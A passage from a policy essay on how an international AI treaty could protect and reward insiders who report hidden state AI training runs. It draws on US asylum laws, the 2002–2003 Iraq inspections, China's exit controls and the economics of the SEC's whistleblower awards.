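| 1955 atomic rewards law | Foreigners whose information about illegal atomic weapons or material earns a reward | No number set | Immediate family |
| 1992 Soviet scientists law | Former Soviet and Baltic scientists with weapons or other high-technology defense expertise | 750 in total, later 950 | Spouses and children, outside the limit |
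| S visa | Informants on crime or terrorism | 200 a year for crime, 50 for terrorism | Spouse, children and parents, if the attorney general agrees |
| Iraqi scientists bill (never became law) | People from Iraqi weapons programs with critical information | 500 in total | Spouse, children, parents and other approved relatives, outside the limit |

The 1949 clause is the closest fit for a defector. Scher and colleagues describe it as covering up to 100 defectors and their families, but the U.S. Code counts relatives toward the 100. That limit is still more than high enough. At the leak rate for cleared Soviet staff, a project with 500 people who know the secret would produce an average of 0.17 informants in two years. If a promise of asylum made them ten times as likely to talk, that would rise to about two informants, or about nine people in total if their families were the size of Chang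 Hsien-yi's.

The clause's purpose is a bigger obstacle than its size. The CIA (1949) told a House committee's staff, while Congress was considering the clause, that it served the intelligence mission and had nothing to do with humanitarian immigration proposals. The agency can use it for people it wants, so someone who reports a violation but knows little else of value has no claim to it. The 1955 law also leaves the decision to officials, with the secretary of state, the attorney general and the head of central intelligence acting together, according to the U.S. Code's *Aliens; waiver of admission requirements*.

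*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends S visas for foreigners who report AI violations, such as breaches of export controls. The visa is for people who inform on criminal organizations, so it would work well for reports of chip smuggling. It fits reports about a foreign government's own training run poorly, since that government may have made the run legal at home. An S visa also lasts at most three years, after which the holder depends on officials to grant permanent residence.

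The 1992 law selected scientists for their expertise and did not require them to reveal anything. Its purpose was partly to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills elsewhere. It is therefore a better precedent for recruiting talent than for protecting informants.

### Iraq's scientists and Resolution 1441

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private. It also let them question Iraqis abroad and help those interviewed and their families leave the country.

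Washington wanted the inspectors to use this power aggressively. The Bush administration asked them to encourage defections, and some officials favored taking weapons experts out of Iraq by force, as Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists*. Hans Blix refused, saying "we are not serving as a defection agency". Britain also pressed him, less bluntly, to hold effective interviews. It supplied a database of about 6,000 names, according to the Iraq Inquiry, and was drawing up a shortlist of people to question first.

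By 10 January 2003 Iraq had all but ruled out interviews abroad, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). Eight days later Faleh Hassan Hamza, who directed a factory that developed lasers for the military, told reporters in Baghdad that an American inspector had offered him a way out while his Iraqi minder was out of the room for three minutes. She had suggested that he accompany his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. Dawn reported that he called these "the methods of the mafia" and vowed never to leave. He could hardly have said anything else to reporters in Saddam's capital, but his story shows how little privacy the inspectors had to make an offer.

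On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage its scientists to accept private interviews, in Iraq or abroad. Inspectors had made only 16 requests, to 13 people, by 28 January, according to the IAEA (2003). In early March Blix said that he had asked an Arab country to host interviews, that Cyprus was another possibility, and that several countries had offered asylum (Fox News' *Blix*). On 7 March he told the Security Council that he would request interviews abroad "shortly" (Blix's *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*). The IAEA had only just settled its own arrangements for interviews abroad when inspections stopped.

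The inspectors left on 18 March without interviewing any scientists abroad. Inside Iraq, Blix's team had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The IAEA interviewed 17 people, two of whom agreed to speak alone and without a tape recorder.

The American offer of residence also came too late. The Senate approved a first version in November 2002, just before it adjourned for the year (Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*), but the House did not act on it. The Senate passed a new version (Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*) on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left and a day after the war began. It went to a House committee four days later and never became law.

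The bill offered poor terms to someone deciding whether to risk her life. She needed critical and reliable information, and had to be willing to give it to the American government and be in danger as a result. Even then the attorney general could turn her down, and no court could review the decision. Until she became a permanent resident, she gave up most of her rights to fight deportation, though she could still object that she would face torture or serious threats at home.

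Iraq is an imperfect test of whether asylum makes people talk, because Saddam's government had ended its main weapons programs years earlier and many of the scientists who refused had no major secret to trade for a visa. It is a better test of whether governments can organize an exit route quickly. In the 130 days between the resolution and the inspectors' departure, they had a superpower's backing and an army on the border, but they did not get one family out. A large training run could be over in three months, which is less time than they had.

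Asylum might have achieved more in the early 1990s, when Iraq had just lost its programs and the people who ran them still had much to reveal. David Kay, an inspector at the time, thought that with the power to offer asylum and bring scientists out, "we could have taken the heart out" of Iraq's weapons program (*U.S. Lures Iraqi Weapons Experts* (2002)). In the same article, the defector Khidhir Hamza said American officials took a year to let him in. He also said the American embassy in Jordan had refused a visa to another Iraqi nuclear engineer, Muayad Naji, whom Iraqi agents then killed in Amman. Hamza's claims call for some caution because Hussein Kamel had called him a professional liar.

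### Leaving China, and staying in America

Chinese AI researchers may find it hard to leave. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported soon afterward that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These were advice and company rules, not a general ban, but Chinese law already lets officials stop people from leaving if their departure might harm national security. A government running a hidden project would almost certainly use that power on its staff.

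An asylum promise would mainly help people on the edge of the project, such as chip dealers, suppliers' engineers, former employees, and researchers who still attend conferences abroad. Making travel routine could extend that help to more people. An agreement could require each developer to send its senior technical staff and their families to a neutral country for a week each year. Because all of them would go, the trip would mark nobody as an informant, and a state that kept an engineer's children at home would attract attention. China would probably resist this strongly, as would American officials responsible for staff with security clearances.

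Foreign researchers make up much of the AI field in the United States. In MacroPolo's count for 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. A Chinese citizen who reported an American violation would not be a refugee, because refugee law concerns danger in a person's own country. She could go home, but her colleagues would almost certainly treat her as a spy, and American prosecutors might too.

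Her right to stay in the country also depends on her job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for foreign engineers, generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave. MIRI's draft forbids states from canceling a visa in retaliation, but an employer could still force her out by firing her. The agreement should let her stay and work for someone else while inspectors investigate her report.

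Some of the same researchers may hear about a project in China from former classmates. These researchers are already abroad, so they could claim asylum immediately, but their parents are usually still in China.

### What a reliable promise would include

MIRI's draft treaty would commit its members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. Scher, one of its writers, thinks guarantees for the family may encourage people to report. The draft leaves most of the practical details open.

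An engineer needs to know whether a country will grant her asylum before she reveals herself. In its recent offer to Iranian informants, the United States mentioned only "possible relocation", which is little reassurance to someone risking prison. She should be able to describe her position and evidence through an anonymous channel, and receive a promise that binds the host country if her account is honest.

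Someone then has to judge whether a person reported in good faith. If the host state decides alone, it will be tempted to favor people with useful secrets. Scher proposes elsewhere that an international judge approve search warrants, and a similar judge could certify good faith. The accused state should neither help choose that judge nor see the file. The host state would run only a security check.

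The promise of asylum will also attract false claims, as it may have done with Curveball. A host country could grant temporary protection after a quick check and permanent residence after a fuller one. The fuller check should test whether the insider told the truth about what she could have known. It should not depend on inspectors finding the data center, because the accused state may have emptied it.

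For an informant, getting out of the country is harder than getting permission to enter another one. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, the police chief of Chongqing, went to the American consulate in Chengdu with information about a murder involving a senior politician's family. He left after about a day, and Beijing officials took him into custody. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for crimes that included defection, although he had never left China. International law gives people no general right to shelter in an embassy. Safe-conduct papers are also a weak way out, because a border guard who sees them learns that their holder is an informant. They would be more useful to someone already abroad. Edward Snowden spent more than five weeks in a Moscow airport in 2013 after Washington cancelled his passport.

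The best plan is often for the whole family to leave on an ordinary trip before anyone reports. The host country would need to have visas ready and ask few questions. Once the report is public, the government may hold any relatives still in the country. The blind activist Chen Guangcheng took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in 2012 and left for New York with his wife and children, but a court jailed his nephew later that year. MIRI's draft agreement partly covers this by also protecting close associates who are in danger. It should also make it a violation to stop an informant's relatives from leaving. The state might still refuse to let them go, but that would support the informant's story.

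Extradition is a smaller risk if the informant goes directly to the rival power, since the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Other hosts have treaties with one or both countries. These treaties usually exclude political offenses, and espionage normally counts as one, but a government can add charges of theft or hacking. American prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property as well as espionage. Members should therefore agree not to extradite anyone for what she had to do to make a protected report.

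A whistleblower may also need guarding. Naji died in a country that had let him in, Israeli agents lured Vanunu out of London, and Russian agents poisoned Skripal in Salisbury. Even without a hostile state involved, 4 of the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied received death threats, and they recommend witness protection in such cases. The rate among all whistleblowers is probably lower, because their sample favors famous cases. A new identity would hurt an AI researcher's career, since she could no longer use her publications to find work.

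Third countries could take in people who don't want to go to a rival power. Snowden applied to about twenty countries, and several replied that he had to be on their soil first. A small state may also fear losing trade with the country the person fled. The International Criminal Court deals with this by signing agreements in advance with states that are willing to take in endangered witnesses. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a dozen countries and not disclose which one took a particular family.

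### Spies and recruiters

Beijing would have good reason to see an asylum clause as an invitation to defect, because the leading American precedent is an intelligence law. MIRI also cites Operation Paperclip, which brought German rocket engineers to work for the United States, as a precedent for managing researchers. Washington would worry that China might send false defectors to learn what the inspectors knew, or welcome American engineers who brought the design of a leading model with them.

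Iraq shows how damaging such suspicion can be. Baghdad accused the inspectors of the 1990s of gathering intelligence for hostile governments. UNMOVIC, the later inspection body, concluded in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that an inspectorate has to be independent and look independent. Blix's refusal to run a defection agency protected UNMOVIC's reputation for independence, but it probably also slowed the interviews abroad.

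Hosting informants in neutral countries would address much of the objection. The host would not be a close ally of the United States or China, or have a leading AI company of its own. International staff would question the informant only about the violation, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could interview her without her consent. This is another reason to exempt informants' reports from the sharing rule in MIRI's draft.

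The talent objection is weaker under a treaty as strict as MIRI's, which forbids members to fund or host prohibited research. A defecting specialist could not lawfully continue her old work anywhere in the coalition. Under a looser agreement that only capped the size of training runs, she would still be valuable, because better algorithms would let her new employer do more within the cap. In that case, the parties could bar her from frontier AI work for a few years and pay her during that time. The ban would be unfair to her and would keep some people silent, but it might be necessary to get both governments to sign.

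Neither government can be sure that a defector will keep secrets unrelated to the violation. Each already runs that risk whenever a researcher travels or changes jobs, and both have services that try to recruit the other's scientists. An asylum clause would add a few more people who might reveal such secrets. In return, each government would gain a way to hear from the other's engineers, which is more valuable to a government that expects to comply.

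## Paying for information, and the other motives of those who report

An engineer with legal protection, a safe channel and a visa for her family still needs a reason to speak up. Conscience, resentment and money can all provide one. Of these, an agreement can directly offer only money, so negotiators would need to know how much payments affect reporting and what they would cost.

### Thirty whistleblowers

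Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. For each case they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the employer and the wrongdoing. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and six come from intelligence agencies. The table shows why the whistleblowers came forward.

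| Motive | People, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | 26 | 87% |
| A grudge | 10 | 33% |
| Money | 8 | 27% |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 27% |
| Hope of gaining status | 1 | 3% |

Many people had several motives. The figures are minimums, because Beri and Baker did not count a motive when the evidence was unclear. They also compared several accounts of each case, because people tend to describe their own motives generously. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only person who may have acted for money alone.

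Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and reporting damaged the careers of about half. Only four (13 percent) sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

The sample contains only people who reported and became well known for it, so it leaves out anyone who kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their job, and most people who stayed anonymous. The 27 percent figure therefore probably understates the effect money could have, especially as only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative, 8 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 46 percent. Because 73 percent of the cases were American, few of these people faced a government that could detain their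 relatives.

Evidence from other groups also suggests that money is seldom the only motive. Beri and Baker cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who had sued under a law that pays them 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Their top three motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Spies are a closer comparison for people who reveal state secrets. In a 2008 report for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig studied Americans who had spied for other countries. Of those active since 1990, 80 percent received no payment, though the authorities caught some of them before they could be paid. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive than money.

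Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organization. In a secret state AI project, that would warn the people hiding it. Many also took months to report. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast for a fraud that lasts three years. A training run that lasts three months could be over before a report that slow.

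### How the American securities program pays

Scher's 2026 paper on research restrictions suggests that rewards for AI insiders could be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Congress created the SEC's reward program in 2010. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. Tipsters can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, but must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them.

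The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials choose the percentage. They pay more for important information and for continued help with the investigation. They pay less to people who waited too long to report or who took part in the wrongdoing. That year, they reduced the awards of eight people for delay and four for taking part. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the claimant, she normally gets the full 30 percent.

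The totals vary widely from year to year. The table combines the SEC's figures with those of two law firms, from Outten & Golden (2026) and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
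| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Scher puts the total paid since 2010 at more than $2 billion, but an individual claimant can't count on a payment. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards also depend on how vigorously the agency pursues offenders. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that penalties and other monetary relief fell to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026. In one 2025 case, the SEC praised an insider for saving its staff much time, then paid nothing because it had collected no money from the offender.

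There is good evidence that rewards encourage people to come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government are often paid under a federal law, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

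### When rewards help and when they backfire

The basic economics fit into one line. An insider reports if

M + qA > C

where M is the value she places on doing the right thing, q is the chance that inspectors confirm her report and pay, A is the award, and C is what reporting will cost her. Suppose M is worth $2 million to her and C is $10 million. If the chance of confirmation is 50 percent, the award has to exceed $16 million. If it is 80 percent, $10 million is enough. Better inspectors therefore make every award more persuasive.

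Yehonatan Givati, a legal scholar, modeled the best size for a reward and concluded that it should rise with the offender's expected gain and with what the whistleblower stands to lose. Beri and Baker point out that both are unusually large in AI, and suggest paying more than the SEC's 30 percent unless the penalties are very large. They would keep the award below the penalty, because otherwise an offender and an accomplice could break the law, report it and split the profit.

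Rewards also attract false reports. A liar has little to lose, and even a 1 percent chance of collecting $16 million is worth $160,000. Curveball, who invented Iraq's mobile laboratories, may have lied for a residence permit, which is worth less than that. Givati argues that how often false reports succeed matters more than how many there are. A company that expects to be punished on false evidence has less reason to obey the rules, and the same would be true of a state.

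The number of tips still matters to the people who have to read them. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent some 12,000 of them. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which works out to 540 to 900 each. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five that year. An AI inspectorate that accepted anonymous tips could not ban people as easily, but it could refuse to consider an award until the claimant supplied a detail that inspectors could check.

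Paying people may also weaken their moral motive for reporting. Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur showed in 2009 that the best policy depends on why people report. Someone who wants to clear her conscience may report regardless of what happens next. Someone who wants to prevent harm will report only if she expects inspectors to act, and someone with a grudge cares most about the punishment. A cash award does little for any of them except cover their costs.

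Experiments on whether rewards increase reporting have had mixed results, according to a review that Beri and Baker cite. In one of the larger experiments, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described misconduct to more than 2,000 American employees and varied the incentives to report it. When people already found the conduct morally offensive, a reward was often unnecessary and could even reduce reporting. Rewards were more effective when people were less offended. An AI researcher who thinks a forbidden run could kill everyone is in the first group, so a small award might be worse than none, because it would make her look as if she were selling information without covering her losses. She should be free to refuse the award or give it away.

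### A state pays no fine

The SEC's awards come entirely from the penalties that offenders pay. This could work for a company that hid a training run from its own government. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, and an award of 10 to 30 percent would be $150 million to $450 million. (The EU does not pay such awards.)

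When a state is the violator, there is usually no fine to share with the informer. Other governments may impose sanctions, which cost the violator money but raise none for a reward. Leo Szilard's 1961 plan relied on the accused government to pay the informer. An AI agreement would instead need a fund that its members paid into in advance and a published list of awards, so that insiders would know what they would receive before taking the risk.

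The SEC's fund held between $319 million and $362 million during fiscal 2025 and earned $16 million in interest. At that rate, a $400 million fund would earn about $19 million a year, enough to pay a $50 million award every two and a half years without new contributions. At the H100 price given earlier, $400 million is less than 5 percent of the cost of the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

A flat award would be easy to exploit. The smallest unmonitored cluster that MIRI's draft treaty forbids would cost just over $500,000. If the award were $20 million, a group could set up an illegal cluster, have one member report it and make a large profit. Awards should rise with the number of chips instead. At about 10 percent of the hardware's price, a report of a 10,000-chip run would earn $30 million. Where the violator has to surrender the chips, as the draft allows, selling them could refill the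 award fund.

### Rewards for weapons secrets

Since 1955, the US law that lets informants settle in the country has also allowed rewards of up to $500,000 for information about illegal atomic weapons or material. That sum was worth about $6 million in today's money when Congress passed the law. There is no well-known case of anyone collecting a reward.

The State Department's Rewards for Justice program, which began in 1984, has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, mostly for information about terrorism. In July 2003 it offered $15 million for each of Saddam Hussein's two sons. Within three weeks an informant revealed where they were hiding, and he received $30 million. Information about a hiding place is easier to sell than information about a weapons program, because anyone in the neighborhood can recognize a famous fugitive and soldiers can check the address the same day.

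Open offers for information on weapons programs have produced much less. In 2014 the United States offered up to $5 million for help in arresting Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman it accused of supplying Iran's missile program, but he was not arrested in the next ten years. The $20 million offer to Iranian informants was made only weeks ago.

Private payments to people already in contact with an intelligence service have a better record. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had paid as much as $10 million to its Swiss agent in Abdul Qadeer Khan's network and the agent's family. But it is unclear how much the money contributed to their cooperation, since they also had reason to fear prosecution and the CIA had approached them first.

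### What a senior researcher would give up

AI researchers are highly paid. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Suppose a senior researcher earns $3 million a year in pay and shares. After reporting a hidden run, she leaves the country and can earn only $500,000 a year for the next five years. She also forfeits $5 million in shares. Keeping one guard on duty at all hours takes about five people, which costs $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. Paying for thirty years of protection would take $9.8 million today, if the money earned 3 percent a year above inflation until it was spent.

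| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost pay, five years | $12.5 million |
| Forfeited shares | $5 million |
| Protection, 30 years | $9.8 million |
| Moving and housing relatives | $1 million |
| Total | $28.3 million |

She bears these costs whether or not inspectors confirm her report. If there is only a 50% chance that they confirm it, an award would have to be $57 million to cover her costs on average, which is more than 20 times the SEC's average award in 2026.

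The agreement could lower that price. If the host country paid for protection and relocation in every honest case, the necessary award would fall to $35 million. If the channel also gave her a 70 percent chance of never being identified, and so of keeping her job, the award would fall to $10.5 million. These figures are all assumptions, but they suggest that secrecy is worth more to her than a larger award. They also leave out prison and harm to relatives, which few people would accept for any amount of money. If her parents cannot leave, raising the award from $20 million to $50 million probably won't change her mind.

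The sums are very different for other people who might know. For a technician earning $100,000 a year, $2 million is 20 years' pay.

### Terms for paying

Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation. This discourages liars, but it also penalizes an honest insider whose government empties the site before inspectors arrive. The fund could instead cover only lost earnings and the cost of protection for anyone who reported honestly, and reserve the award for confirmed reports. Missing chips whose serial numbers match the insider's account could count as confirmation, even if inspectors never found the training run. The fund could hold the money abroad while she stayed in the country, because sudden wealth would expose her.

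An AI fund should pay more for early reports. The SEC's percentage-based awards can give people a reason to let a fraud grow, which is partly why the SEC reduces awards for delay. The fund could pay the full award only for a report that arrives before training finishes, and half for a later one. It should also drop the SEC's practice of paying more to people who first reported internally.

Suppliers and builders should qualify, because each might hold one piece of the evidence. A chip dealer might know that 10,000 chips went to a shell company, and an electrician might know of a new building with its own substation. The SEC already divides awards among several people according to how important their information was and when they gave it. The inspectorate's own staff should not qualify, because finding violations is their job.

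Many insiders will have helped to break the rules. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit, and nearly everyone who knew enough to report a hidden training run would be complicit in it. In American cartel cases, immunity has encouraged companies to confess. In 1993 the Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first company to confess to price-fixing before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, partly because each member of a cartel had to worry that another would confess first.

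An AI agreement could promise the first person to report a hidden training run that no other member state would prosecute her, seize her assets or refuse her a visa for her part in it. People who reported it later would get reduced penalties. The violating state would ignore this at home, so the promise would matter most to people who hoped to travel or doubted that their government would last. People who ordered the run could also receive immunity, because they know the most, but not an award, since that could lead them to start a run in order to be paid for reporting it.

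An insider may also be unsure whether she has seen a violation. Beri and Baker recommend an office that advises people before they report. Its most useful service would be to tell an anonymous caller whether a particular training run was on the register.

### Paying people to betray their country

Scher and colleagues considered including cash awards in MIRI's draft treaty. Article X mentions "incentives" for whistleblowers but does not provide for payment, and the commentary warns that some would see such awards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Iran's reaction to the American offer shows how easily a government can use that argument.

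The objection is strongest when a rival pays. Awards would look less like espionage if they came from a fund to which all members contributed, and if the terms were the same for an American who reported Washington as for a Chinese engineer who reported Beijing. They would also reward people for enforcing a rule their own government had accepted. Members could promise not to add to the awards, though nobody could stop an intelligence service from doing so in secret. Some suspicion would remain, because $30 million is a greater temptation in a country where researchers earn less.

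Governments that object to paying informants often do it themselves. In 2017 Beijing's state security bureau offered citizens up to 500,000 yuan, then about $70,000, for reports of foreign spies. A state with a hidden AI training run could offer its staff similar rewards for reporting a colleague who seemed likely to talk.

A state could also buy insiders' silence, but it would have to pay all of them, while the fund pays only those who talk. An even chance of a $30 million award is worth $15 million on average. Matching that for 500 people would cost the state $7.5 billion, nearly the price of the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP. For 50 people it would cost $750 million, and threats are cheaper in either case.
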